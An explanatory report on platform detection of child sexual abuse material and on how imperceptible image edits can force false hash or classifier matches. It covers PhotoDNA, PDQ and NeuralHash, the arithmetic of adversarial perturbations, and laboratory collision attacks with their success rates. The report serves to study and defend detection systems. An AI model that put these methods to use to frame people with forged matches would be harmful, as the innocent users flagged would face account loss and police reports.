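# Imperceptible image edits that trigger detectors of child sexual abuse material

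## How platforms scan images for child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery that depicts the sexual abuse or exploitation of children. Many online platforms check for it in the pictures and videos that users upload. Staff cannot look at every upload, so software checks them first. Some software computes a short fingerprint of each upload, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of known abuse images. Platforms may also run a classifier, a trained model that scores how well an image, even a new one, fits a category. Both methods sometimes flag harmless images (false positives) and miss abusive ones (false negatives).

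In laboratory tests, researchers have deliberately caused false positives by altering harmless pictures, too slightly for people to notice, so that their hashes matched those of quite different images. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), published by the British communications regulator Ofcom, lists such attacks among the weaknesses of hash matching but adds that there is little evidence on how well they would scale to systems in use. There is no documented case of anyone using an invisible edit to trigger a live CSAM detector. The harm such an edit could do depends on what happens to a picture after the software flags it.

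### From upload to police report

When a phone uploads a photograph to cloud storage, the provider's server may compute the photograph's hash and compare it with a list of hashes of known CSAM. Much of that list comes from child-protection organisations. The central one in the United States is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that runs the national clearing house for reports of CSAM. Its analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list NCMEC shares with technology companies. At the end of 2025 that list held more than 12.1 million hashes and 78 companies used it, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Some companies check the entries again. Google vice-president Jasper (2022) wrote in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* that the company independently reviewed every supposed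 CSAM hash before using it.

If the photograph matches an entry, the system flags it. If not, a platform with a classifier may score the photograph, and a high score also leads to a flag. Jasper reported that about 90% of the imagery Google sent to NCMEC in 2022 matched known material.

The next step is human review, in which a person inspects the flagged image before the platform acts, though practices differ between platforms. Google now states that people review all newly identified CSAM before the company acts on it. Its practice for copies of known images is less clear. Google's *Continuing the fight against child sexual abuse online* describes a system, begun in 2008, that reported such copies automatically without reviewing them again, while Jasper wrote that reviewers help to confirm both hash matches and classifier findings.

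For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people, including police officers, platform employees and NCMEC staff. They found that platforms consider their own capacity and their moderators' well-being when deciding whether a person should view a file before it goes to NCMEC. One interviewee described a company that turned on PhotoDNA, a widely used hashing tool from Microsoft. Within 90 minutes, the tool had flagged enough files, many of them false positives, to occupy the company's small moderation team for eight months.

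Once Google confirms that a file is CSAM, it removes the file and reports it to NCMEC. Depending on the severity, it may also warn the user, restrict some services or disable the whole account. Reviewers will consider up to two appeals from a user who loses an account. American law requires platforms to report CSAM that they know about but does not require them to look for it. In the European Union, the legal basis for voluntary scanning lapsed in April 2026. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* records a July announcement that this legal basis would return until April 2028, excluding certain end-to-end encrypted messages.

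NCMEC then tries to locate the uploader and sends the report to a suitable police force. A checkbox on its reporting form, labelled "File Viewed by Company", can affect whether NCMEC and the police need a warrant to open a file. In 2016 and 2021, two federal appeals courts held that they need one if nobody at the platform had opened the file. Two other appeals courts have allowed investigators to open such a file without a warrant if its hash matches that of a file that platform staff had already viewed and confirmed. According to Grossman and colleagues, NCMEC responded to the rulings by no longer vetting files unless the platform confirms that a person viewed them or that they were publicly available. Many police forces now get a warrant before opening a file.

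A false match can pass from a server to a police force before anyone has looked at the picture. An invisibly altered photograph would still look harmless to the first person who opened it, so how soon someone looks is one of the main limits on the harm a forged match could do.

### Exact hashes, perceptual hashes and classifiers

An exact, or cryptographic, hash function such as MD5 computes a fingerprint from the bytes of a file. Changing one pixel produces an unrelated hash, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical, and false positives are negligible unless someone has put a wrong entry on the list. Exact hashing misses a great many copies, however, because resizing a picture is enough to break the match and some services resize pictures on upload. It is also of little use to someone who wants to get a harmless picture flagged, because finding a second file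 with a given hash is computationally infeasible if the hash function is secure.

A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of an image, designed so that images that look alike get identical or similar fingerprints. It can identify a known picture after a change of format, mild compression or the addition of a small logo. However, it can miss a copy that has been edited more heavily, and it can match two unrelated pictures whose hashes happen to be similar. Ofcom stresses that the comparison is of the whole picture, not the objects in it. Nearly identical photographs of two different hamburgers may well match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

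Neither kind of hash can find a newly made abuse image, because the image is not yet on any list. Platforms use classifiers to look for these images. Classifiers' errors are harder to reason about, partly because the category's boundaries are unclear. American law covers the "lascivious exhibition" of a child's genitals, and courts judge this by weighing factors such as the focus of the image, the setting, and whether it was designed to arouse the viewer. An innocent photograph of a baby in the bath and one made for sexual purposes may differ mainly in those respects. Age is also hard to judge, because an adult of 22 can look 17. Jasper wrote that Google designed its classifier not to flag ordinary bath-time pictures. An employee of another platform told Grossman and colleagues that its AI tool had wrongly identified many files as CSAM and that the platform had been submitting them automatically.

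To trigger a hash matcher, an attacker must alter a harmless picture so that its hash is close to a specific entry on the list, whereas to trigger a classifier, the picture only has to score above the platform's cut-off.

### How perceptual hashing works

Most perceptual hash functions follow the same basic steps. The software standardizes each image, usually by shrinking it and often by converting it to grey. It then extracts features, turns them into a string of digits, and measures the distance between that string and those on the list.

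Ofcom gives a simplified example of how software computes a hash. The software converts a picture to grey, shrinks it and divides it into a grid of five by five cells. It averages the brightness within each cell, then writes 1 if the cell is brighter than the average of all the cells and 0 if it is darker. Reading the grid row by row gives the hash, which in Ofcom's example is 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. The software compares two hashes by counting the positions at which they differ, which is called the Hamming distance.

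Functions in real use differ mainly in the features they extract:

- PhotoDNA also divides the picture into squares, but it records roughly how strong the edges are in each square. Its hash is 1,152 bits long.
- PDQ, from Meta, treats the picture as a sum of waves, in the way that one can break a sound into tones. Functions of this family keep the slow waves, which carry the broad pattern of light and dark, and drop the fast ones, which carry fine detail.
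- NeuralHash, from Apple, passes the picture through a neural network that produces a list of numbers describing it. A further step turns those numbers into 96 bits, each of which records the side of a fixed dividing plane on which the description falls.

All of these methods discard most of the picture, which lets them tolerate resizing and compression but also makes some false matches unavoidable. The toy hash has 25 binary digits, which gives about 33.5 million possible values. There are vastly more possible photographs than that, so some must share a hash. Longer hashes make this rarer but can't prevent it. When two different-looking, unaltered images have matching hashes, the match is called a natural collision. Ofcom reproduces two such photographs that have the same NeuralHash. Images with few features are especially prone to natural collisions, so PDQ computes a quality score alongside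 each hash to flag them.

The rule for a match fits on one line. Write H(x) for the hash of an upload x, d for the distance between two hashes, and τ for the match threshold, the largest distance that the system still counts as a match. The system flags x if the list contains at least one hash h for which

d(H(x), h) ≤ τ.

One entry is enough, and with millions of entries on a list every upload has millions of chances to match by accident.

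An invented example shows that the choice of τ is a compromise. In it, the listed image has Ofcom's 25-digit hash, and five uploads arrive, of which three are copies of that image and two are unrelated.

| Upload | Digits that differ | Threshold of 3 | Threshold of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, compressed | 1 | flagged | flagged |
| Copy with a logo | 3 | flagged | flagged |
| Copy, heavily cropped | 7 | missed (false negative) | flagged |
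| Unrelated beach photograph | 5 | not flagged | flagged (false positive) |
| Unrelated portrait | 12 | not flagged | not flagged |

The strict setting misses the cropped copy, and the loose setting catches it but also flags the beach photograph. No threshold sorts all five correctly, because the beach photograph is closer to the listed image than the cropped copy is. A better hash function might separate the two.

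Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found the same trade-off in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* when they ran PhotoDNA on photographs of faces with thresholds of 150 and 175, on a distance scale that differs from the digit count above. The lower threshold produced fewer false positives but substantially more false negatives. More human review can partly compensate for a loose threshold. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* recommends this for matching that is set to catch as much as possible, though it covers intimate images, not CSAM. A loose threshold also makes it easier to cause a false match by deliberately altering a picture, because the picture needs to change less.

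### Altered images, hidden content and innocent-looking frames

A perturbation is a deliberate change to pixel values meant to alter a machine's output. Ordinary compression also changes pixel values, but it is not a perturbation because it is not meant to change the image's hash. A perturbation is imperceptible if people do not notice it under stated viewing conditions. The conditions must be stated because someone may notice a change when comparing the altered image with the original on a large screen but miss it in a thumbnail.

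With these terms, we can distinguish three situations that are easy to confuse because in each one a person sees a harmless picture, but a detector flags the file or should flag it.

This report is about harmless images that have been invisibly altered so that a detector flags them as child sexual abuse material. The altered image is still harmless, so any flag is a false positive. If the detector matches hashes, the false positive is a forced collision, which is a match produced by deliberately altering an image.

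If someone hides CSAM inside a file that appears ordinary, a flag is correct, and a scanner that lets the file through has produced a false negative.

A recording of abuse can contain frames that show nothing illegal in themselves, such as an empty room. Tools for video often work frame by frame. PhotoDNA for Video hashes selected frames, and Google's *Tools for partners* describes a separate product, CSAI Match, that finds known abusive segments within videos. If the hash of the empty-room frame is on a list, a still image of the room will match, and the match correctly identifies the image's source. NCMEC has a related category, "exploitative" content, for imagery of identified victims that may not itself meet the legal definition of CSAM. It includes non-pornographic material associated with CSAM, and NCMEC notifies platforms about it so that they can remove it.

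A reviewer who finds an innocent-looking picture behind a flag cannot tell from its appearance alone whether the detector erred by chance, someone altered the picture to trigger the detector, or the picture is a frame from a known abuse recording. Someone has to compare it with the listed original to find out, and very few people are allowed to do that.

### Which detectors outsiders can examine

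An attacker's chance of success depends on how much access they have to the detector. In a white-box setting, the attacker knows the detector's inner workings, while in a black-box setting they can only observe its outputs.

PDQ has been fully public since Meta released it under an open-source licence in 2019. Microsoft developed PhotoDNA with Dartmouth College in 2009 and licenses it to companies and police forces that qualify, but has never published the exact algorithm. Leaked code nevertheless lets outsiders compute the PhotoDNA hash of any picture. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used that code as a black box and confirmed that their results hold for the version now deployed. Apple built NeuralHash for on-device scanning, which means checking images on the user's own phone or computer, often before encryption. Apple announced its scanning plan in 2021 and later withdrew it. Anyone able to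 take a phone's files apart can access the software on it, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted the NeuralHash network from an iPhone.

Access to classifiers is more tightly controlled. Google's *Fighting child sexual abuse online* invites organisations to apply to use its classifier, the Content Safety API, and Google decides which applicants meet its criteria. The hash lists are not public either. Ofcom says that secrecy makes attacks harder, but that public scrutiny could help reduce accidental errors and might make the public more willing to accept scanning.

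Publishing the hash lists would not be enough to let outsiders verify them, because a hash does not show what its image depicts and checking an entry requires the image. NCMEC keeps a store of material that Stamos (2026), in *Online Child Sexual Exploitation*, describes as "otherwise illegal to hold". Federal law makes possession a crime, and Grossman and colleagues note that sharing CSAM is illegal whatever the sharer's intent. Independent researchers therefore cannot lawfully collect real CSAM to measure a detector's errors or confirm that every hash on a list belongs there.

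Independent researchers have had to use substitute images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used a public collection of celebrity portraits, reasoning that human faces are at least relevant to CSAM. They acknowledge that mostly frontal pictures of famous people probably do not capture the variety of the real material. They also asked organisations with access to CSAM data to help with a proper test, but none had agreed by the time they submitted their paper.

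## Why a change too small to see can alter a machine's verdict

The reason an invisible edit can change a detector's output is mostly arithmetic, so researchers can work it out without real abuse images. A detector reduces many thousands of pixel values to one score or one short hash. Tiny changes to individual pixels can add up in that calculation, even though a person sees almost no difference in the picture. Their combined effect depends on how the detector combines the pixels and what the software does to the picture first.

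### Adding up one-level changes

A greyscale image usually stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The greys 128 and 129 look almost identical.

The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Write x for the n pixel values and w for the n weights. The score is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

and the classifier flags the picture if the score exceeds a cut-off. Now suppose that someone changes each pixel by some amount δᵢ, which is at most ε levels up or down. Pixel i then moves the score by at most ε|wᵢ|, so the whole edit moves it by at most

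ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

The edit reaches this limit if it brightens every pixel with a positive weight by ε and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by ε.

A 360 × 360 picture has 129,600 pixels. If every weight has the same size a, whether positive or negative, an aligned change of one level per pixel moves the score by 129,600a. Random noise has a much smaller effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by one level, each pixel adds either a or −a to the score, and most of these contributions cancel. Their total is zero on average. The variances add up to 129,600a², so the total's typical size (the standard deviation) is 360a. The aligned change therefore moves the score 360 times as far as the noise typically does, although both edits alter every pixel by one level. For n pixels, the ratio is √n.

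In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument for linear classifiers. They compared the effect to "accidental steganography", because the classifier responds to a faint signal that happens to match its weights. They also found that an ordinary network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits altered with aligned changes. Training on such altered digits cut the error rate to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. The aligned changes were as large as a quarter of the brightness range, so they were clearly visible.

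Even a large shift in the score may not change the verdict, because the score may start far from the cut-off. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that w·x also grows as pictures get larger, so an edit with a fixed ε may never move the score across the cut-off. A simple case shows when this is right. Suppose the cut-off is zero, half of the weights are a and the other half are −a. If σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values and r is the correlation between the pixels and the weights, the score is naσr. An aligned change moves the score by naε, so it can push the score past zero once ε is larger than σr, regardless of the number of pixels. If σ is 50 levels, this takes a change of about one level when the correlation is 0.02 and about ten levels when it is 0.2.

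So the objection holds for pictures that clearly resemble the pattern of the weights, but its conclusion that linear classifiers do not have the problem at all is too strong. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that, in general, a small change can alter the verdict if the score is close to zero compared with the length of the weight vector.

### From a linear score to a neural network

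Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are not linear overall, but for small changes a network's score behaves much like a linear one. The gradient takes the place of the weights. It lists how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The gradient differs from picture to picture, but the same sum gives approximately the largest shift that a small edit can cause.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this vulnerability is partly a result of design, since engineers choose components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. In one demonstration, they changed the pixel values in a photograph by an amount corresponding to the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file, and the image classifier GoogLeNet put the photograph in a different category.

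The linear argument needs a correction for networks, because engineers usually start a network with smaller weights if it has more inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed this out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. The typical starting weight is about 1/√n, or 1/360 in the example above, so an aligned one-level change moves the score by 360 and random noise moves it by about 1. The ratio is the same as before, but the aligned shift now grows with √n instead of n. They proved this growth for untrained networks of most common designs. In their experiments it persisted after training, although strong regularisation, here a penalty on large gradients, weakened and eventually removed it.

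Newer experiments also found that larger pictures are easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. They shrank each picture to four sizes, trained separate classifiers for each size, and measured how large an edit had to be to fool a classifier in 90% of cases. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures, even though they compared only the most robust classifier at each size. For food, the typical change per pixel fell from about 4.5 grey levels to 1.9. For the AI-generated pictures, it fell from 2.2 levels to less than half a level, and rounding to whole levels could undo part of an edit that faint.

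Someone who wants a harmless picture flagged needs the classifier to give one particular wrong answer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that forcing a chosen category took a somewhat larger edit than causing any error, but that the difference was smaller for larger pictures. Their classifiers sorted seeds, dishes and image generators, so the numbers do not apply to a CSAM classifier.

Researchers disagree about the underlying cause. According to some geometric theories, almost every picture in a space with very many dimensions lies close to the edge of its category, provided that the pictures in each category are spread out fairly evenly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that pictures in real categories are tightly bunched, and more so at higher resolution, which contradicts that assumption. Yet the attacks still became easier as resolution increased.

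### Near-identical colours in a four-cell hash

Hash matchers turn brightness into yes-or-no decisions rather than producing a score for a category, and a small change can reverse a decision when the values being compared are nearly equal. For example, a toy hash with four cells, which works like Ofcom's 25-digit example, assigns 1 to a cell brighter than the mean of all four and 0 to any other.

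| Brightness of the cells | Mean | Hash | Smallest gap between a cell and the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128, 128, 128, 128 | 128 | 0000 | 0 |
| 129, 128, 129, 128 | 128.5 | 1010 | 0.5 |
| 255, 0, 255, 0 | 127.5 | 1010 | 127.5 |
| 40, 90, 150, 200 | 120 | 0011 | 30 |

To a person, the first two pictures look the same plain grey, and the third has bold white and black bands. The hash gives the second and third pictures identical fingerprints because it records only which cells are brighter than the mean, not by how much. Brightening two cells of the plain grey picture by one level is enough to make its fingerprint match that of the banded picture exactly.

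The hash of the photograph in the last row is much harder to change. It depends on the gap between each cell and the mean, and each gap is a linear score like the one described above. The absolute weights in that score add up to 1.5, with 0.75 from the cell's own pixels and 0.75 from all the others. A change of one level per pixel can therefore move a gap by at most 1.5 levels, however many pixels the picture has. The smallest gap is 30 levels, so changing any of the four bits takes an edit of at least 20 levels.

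Matching a particular entry is even harder. To give this photograph the hash 1010, an attacker would have to make its darkest cell brighter than its brightest one, which takes a change of 81 levels. If the detector also accepted hashes that differ by one bit, a change of 54 levels would be enough. With either change, the image would no longer look like the original photograph.

Random noise barely changes the cell averages. In a picture of 360 × 360 pixels, each cell contains 32,400 pixels, and random one-level noise typically moves a cell's average by only 1/180 of a level. In a perfectly flat picture, however, even that shift can determine a bit of the hash if the software keeps fractions, so the hash may reflect little more than noise.

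Real hash functions have many more bits than the toy hash. Its closest relative, aHash, compares 64, 144 or 256 cells with their mean in the version examined in Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer's *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*. PDQ compares the strengths of 256 slow waves with their median, or middle value. With this many comparisons, almost any photograph will have some values close to the dividing line, and so some weak bits that the four-cell example lacks.

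An attacker would have to change many bits at once, though. Two unrelated PDQ hashes differ in about 128 of their 256 bits on average, and pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), the documentation for a Go version of PDQ, gives Meta's recommended match threshold as 31. A typical forced match would therefore need to change at least 97 of those differing bits. The best edit for one bit may push another in the wrong direction, so the largest possible shift in a single score overstates how much one edit can change the whole hash. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer nevertheless forced exact matches in the laboratory against several hashes, including pHash, a relative of PDQ.

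### What shrinking does to dithered pictures

Dithering mixes pixels of a few colours so that they blend into another colour, as black dots on white paper look grey from a distance. Shrinking a picture has a similar effect, because the software usually replaces each block of pixels with its average colour.

Suppose a picture contains only the greys 128 and 129, and the software shrinks it to the four cells of the toy hash. If half the pixels in every cell are 129, each cell averages 128.5, so the fine pattern disappears and the hash is 0000.

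If the mixture of pixel values varies from cell to cell, the cell averages differ. Suppose three quarters of the pixels are 129 in the first and third cells, one quarter are 129 in the second and fourth, and the rest are 128. The averages are then 128.75, 128.25, 128.75 and 128.25, and the hash is 1010. The cells form a coarse pattern with a contrast of half a level, although a single pixel can store only whole levels.

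Rounding can then make the pattern stronger or remove it. If the software rounds these averages to whole numbers, they become 129, 128, 129 and 128, which doubles the contrast. Averages of 128.4 and 128.1 would both become 128, which would remove the pattern.

Fine patterns can behave unpredictably if the software picks one pixel from each block instead of averaging, because the result depends on which pixel it picks. PDQ avoids most of this problem. pkg.go.dev's *gopdq* (2026), the documentation of another Go version, quotes Meta's design paper, which prescribes a weighted average over blocks to produce a 64 × 64 picture. The paper also recommends first reducing larger pictures to 512 × 512 with any standard resizing tool. The documentation warns that its hashes may not exactly match those from Meta's own example program because these tools differ. An edit that only just changes the hash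 in one version may therefore fail in another.

Shrinking an image also limits how much an edit can change a neural network's score. A network that receives a 64 × 64 copy has 4,096 inputs instead of 129,600. By the √n rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, an aligned one-level change in the copy would shift an untrained network's score by about 64 instead of 360.

An edit that has to survive resizing may also need to be larger, because only some of the possible patterns survive. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) cites earlier theorems on edits restricted to some of the available directions, in which the smallest sufficient edit grows with the square root of the ratio of total directions to allowed ones. If shrinking an image from 360 × 360 to 90 × 90 leaves one direction in sixteen, the edit would have to be roughly four times as large. This is only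 a rough estimate, since the surviving directions may be the ones that matter most to the detector.

### Recompression and colour conversion

Many services compress a picture again after upload. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, divides a picture into small blocks and describes each block as a sum of waves. It saves space by rounding the strength of each wave to a multiple of a fixed step, using larger steps for the fine waves that people notice least.

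This rounding can erase an edit or enlarge it. Suppose the step is 10. If an edit raises a wave's strength from 0 to 3, JPEG rounds it back to 0. If the edit raises the strength from 14 to 16, JPEG rounds the original to 10 and the edited version to 20, so a difference of 2 becomes a difference of 10. Compression may therefore strengthen an edit's effect on the detector, or make the edit easier for a person to see.

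In tests without an attacker, compression barely affects PDQ. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested it on 225,887 images that Australian police had classified as child exploitation material. Converting each image to a randomly chosen file format left about 95% of the hashes unchanged and altered another 5% by two bits. After conversion, 99.96% of the images stayed within the match threshold of 30.

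The two-bit changes fit the idea of weak bits. PDQ's median divides the 256 values into equal halves, so when one value crosses the median, another normally has to cross in the opposite direction. In some photographs, format conversion apparently makes a single pair of nearly equal values switch sides of the median.

*Similarity at scale* (Cole, 2026) reports how stronger changes affected the PDQ hash of one example picture. Compressing the file to a fifth of its size altered 2 of the hash's 256 bits, resizing altered 10, and adding noise to 40% of the pixels altered 14. A different picture's hash differed in 120 bits. These results show that PDQ tolerates accidental changes, but they don't establish a limit on how much an aligned change of the same size could alter the hash.

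The evidence that recompressing images protects neural networks is mixed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues applied JPEG compression to images before some of their classifiers processed them. With one type of classifier and the largest AI-generated pictures, this raised the mean squared change needed for a successful attack about 62-fold. With the same type of classifier and food photographs of the same size, the change needed fell by about a third. Noise-removal software raised it about 18-fold for that classifier on the food photographs. A platform could not assume from these results that compressing uploads would protect its detector.

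Converting colour to grey discards information in a different way. The *pdqhash-go* version of PDQ uses a common formula:

grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue.

A medium grey can have red, green and blue values of 128. Raising blue by one level gives a grey value of 128.114, so software that rounds would return it to 128 and lose the edit. Raising green by one level instead gives 128.587, which would round to 129. A person would struggle to tell either colour from the original. Pdqhash-go keeps the fractions at this step, so both differences would survive it.

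Two colours that look nothing alike can also become the same grey. A red of 200 with no green or blue converts to 59.8, and a green of 102 with no red or blue converts to about 59.9, so both round to 60. A person could easily read lettering in that red on a background of that green, but a hash function that worked from the rounded grey picture could not detect it.

### A minimum-contrast rule

The toy hash fails on the grey picture because it treats a gap of half a level the same as a gap of 127.5. The software can fix this by accepting a hash only if every cell differs from the mean by at least, say, 10 levels. It then rejects the picture with cells 129, 128, 129, 128 without comparing it with the list. It accepts the bold bands, whose gaps are 127.5, and the photograph, whose smallest gap is 30.

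An edit of ε levels moves a gap by at most 1.5ε, as calculated earlier, so changing any bit of an accepted picture's hash takes an edit of at least 7 levels. An attacker would have to change every cell of a plain grey picture by 10 levels, instead of two cells by one, to give it an acceptable hash of 1010.

The rule also makes the software ignore pictures that it might have matched correctly. Cells of 40, 118, 150 and 180 have plenty of contrast, but their mean is 122 and the second cell is only 4 levels away from it, so the rule rejects the picture. If that picture were on the list, the rejection would be a false negative. The problem would be much worse with 256 bits, since nearly every photograph has some values close to the dividing line. To work with a long hash, the rule would have to ignore the weak bits or tolerate a certain number of them.

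PDQ's quality score, which runs from 0 to 100, does part of this job. The pdqhash-go code shrinks the picture to 64 × 64, compares the brightness of neighbouring cells and adds up the differences, counting any difference below 1% of the brightness range as zero. This threshold is about 2.5 levels, so a plain grey picture with a one-level pattern scores zero. The *pdq* documentation quotes Meta's recommendation to discard hashes with a score of 49 or less. A system that follows this advice would discard that picture's hash.

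However, the quality score does not strictly enforce a minimum contrast, because it describes the picture as a whole and does not measure how far each of the 256 values is from the median. A detailed photograph can have an excellent score and still have weak bits. The score can also be low when the coarse contrast is strong. If brightness rises by 2 levels from each column to the next, the picture spans 126 levels from left to right, but every difference between neighbours counts as zero, so the total is also zero. The score therefore protects well against nearly flat pictures, but it does not guarantee protection against carefully chosen changes to an ordinary photograph.

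The score also protects only operators who use it, because both Go versions return it with the hash and leave the operator to discard unreliable hashes.

### Whether live detectors share these weaknesses

This arithmetic does not show that any live CSAM detector has these weaknesses. Whether a classifier has them depends on the size of the pictures it receives, how strongly its makers regularised it, and how far below the cut-off harmless pictures usually score. For a hash matcher, it depends on the match threshold, the resizing method, the entries on the list, and whether the operator discards low-quality hashes. A nearly flat upload, for example, could cause a false match only if the system accepted its hash and the list contained an entry close enough to it. The theory also cannot establish what caused any particular false flag, including those behind the Discord bans covered in a later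 section.

Ordinary performance tests measure how a detector handles accidental changes, so they do not settle whether a deliberate edit could alter its verdict. Steinebach evaluated PhotoDNA under normal conditions and explicitly excluded attacks. PhotoDNA may have a safeguard similar to PDQ's quality score, but its algorithm is unpublished, and even a complete description would omit the settings that each platform chooses.

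## Laboratory attacks that force false matches

Since 2020, several research groups have altered harmless pictures until their hashes matched those of quite different pictures. They ran copies of the hash functions on their own computers and used ordinary photographs in place of abuse images. Researchers who knew how a hash function worked could force a match for nearly every picture. Those who used only its outputs reported results ranging from complete success to complete failure, largely because they set different limits on the attacker. All of them assumed that the attacker knew which hash to match, although real hash lists are secret.

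### Why it is hard to match a chosen fingerprint

Finding any two pictures that share a hash is much easier than matching one particular hash. Ofcom's 25-digit toy hash has about 33.5 million possible values. If all of them are equally common, someone hashing random pictures needs about 33.5 million attempts on average to hit one chosen value. But only about 7,000 pictures are needed for a better than even chance that two of them match, because each new picture can match any earlier one, and 7,000 pictures form about 24.5 million pairs.

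For an ideal hash of k bits, in which every bit is independent and evenly distributed, it takes about 2^k attempts to match a chosen value and about 2^(k/2) to find any matching pair. For NeuralHash, which has 96 bits, that is about 8 × 10²⁸ attempts to match a chosen value and about 2⁴⁸, or 280 trillion, to find any matching pair. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel give the latter as the theoretical figure. Real perceptual hashes fall well short of this ideal, and unaltered photographs can collide much sooner.

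A random matching pair does not help an attacker who wants a harmless picture flagged, because neither picture is on the list. The harmless picture has to match an entry on the list, which is easier when the list is long, since any entry will do. If a list held 12.1 million NeuralHashes, as many entries as NCMEC's list had at the end of 2025, the expected number of attempts would fall to about 6.5 × 10²¹, which is still far too many to try.

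Cryptographers call forcing a false match a second-preimage attack. It is feasible against a perceptual hash because this kind of hash, unlike a cryptographic one, changes gradually as the picture changes. The attacker can therefore see whether an edit brings the hash closer to the target, and build on the edits that do. In the largest experiment on NeuralHash, a forced match took 1,190 steps on average.

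### Attacks with full knowledge of the hash function

In 2020, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer of Facebook attacked nine 256-bit hash functions, with full knowledge of each function. Three, including pHash, follow fixed rules, and the other six use neural networks trained to recognise objects. The pictures came from ImageNet, a public collection of photographs sorted by subject. For each version of the attack, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of pictures with different subjects and 1,000 pairs with the same subject, then altered one picture in each pair to try to give it the other's hash. They counted a match only when all 256 bits agreed.

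The attacks succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the hash function. An unaltered picture had the same hash as another at most 0.2% of the time, so chance explains almost none of these matches. Pairs of pictures with the same subject were slightly easier to match and needed smaller changes.

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer's own measurements suggest that the changes they called "minuscule" were larger than that. They used structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures and equals 1 if the pictures are identical. The average score was between 0.61 and 0.76 for each of the seven hash functions with a reported score. Scores that low usually go with visible damage, although SSIM is a formula and not a test with viewers. The researchers had tuned the attack to produce as many matches as possible, which made the pictures look somewhat worse.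 Their experiment showed that an attacker could force exact matches between almost any two pictures, but not that the edits could stay invisible.

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer also tested attackers who knew only part of the system. The three rule-based functions shrink pictures in similar ways, and an attacker who knew only the shrinking method could force matches under any of them. Attacks on one neural network often worked on others with a similar design. But pictures altered to match under a rule-based function rarely matched under a neural one, and vice versa. They therefore suggested using both kinds together, so that an edit would have to fool both.

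Apple announced its NeuralHash plan in August 2021, and outsiders soon produced a forced collision. The news site 9to5Mac pointed out that causing a false positive in the live system would also require the CSAM hash database, which developers could not access. Apple replied that the version people had examined was not the final one.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, then measured how often such an attack would succeed. They extracted NeuralHash from a Mac, so they knew its inner workings. As a substitute for the CSAM database, they hashed 20,580 photographs of dogs. They then altered each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures to match the dog hash closest to its own. They again counted only exact matches, here of all 96 bits, and succeeded with 90.81% of the pictures.

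The altered pictures looked much better than those of 2020. The average SSIM was 0.96, partly because Struppek and colleagues penalised visible differences during the attack. Their measurements correspond to a typical change of about 4 levels out of 255 in each colour value, but the largest change in a picture averaged about 40 levels. They reported that most altered pictures contained patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice. In one example, a photograph of a protest march looks almost unchanged but has the same hash as an unrelated picture.

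Two features of the experiment made the attacker's task easier. First, Struppek and colleagues targeted the dog hash closest to each picture's own hash. If NeuralHash's bits behaved like independent coin tosses, a picture's hash would differ from a random dog hash in 48 bits on average, but from the closest of 20,580 in only about 30. An attacker who knew only one listed hash would usually have to change more bits. Second, they mainly altered pictures already shrunk to 360 × 360 pixels, the size NeuralHash uses, although they showed a few examples at other sizes.

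The attacks stopped as soon as the hashes matched, so some hash bits were probably close to the dividing line between 0 and 1, where later compression could flip them. Apple's design required several matches from one account before anyone could decrypt and review the pictures, so even an exact forced match would not have been enough by itself to allow a review.

### Attacks that use only the hash function's outputs

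PhotoDNA and PDQ were harder to attack than NeuralHash because the standard methods for fooling neural networks are harder to apply to their calculations. In *Squint Hard Enough* (2023), Prokos, Fendley and colleagues got round this by treating both functions as black boxes. They computed hashes with the leaked PhotoDNA program and Meta's public PDQ code, and used the results to find small changes that brought a picture's hash closer to the target's. The attacker needed the target's hash but not the target picture.

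The researchers tested 30 random pairs of ImageNet photographs on each function. All 30 attacks on PDQ succeeded. On PhotoDNA, 17 of the 30 succeeded within 20,000 steps, which took about four hours. In a separate comparison of different versions of the PhotoDNA attack, success rates ranged from 83% to 90%. In one pair, the attack gave a picture of a kayak a PhotoDNA hash close to that of a picture of a toilet bowl.

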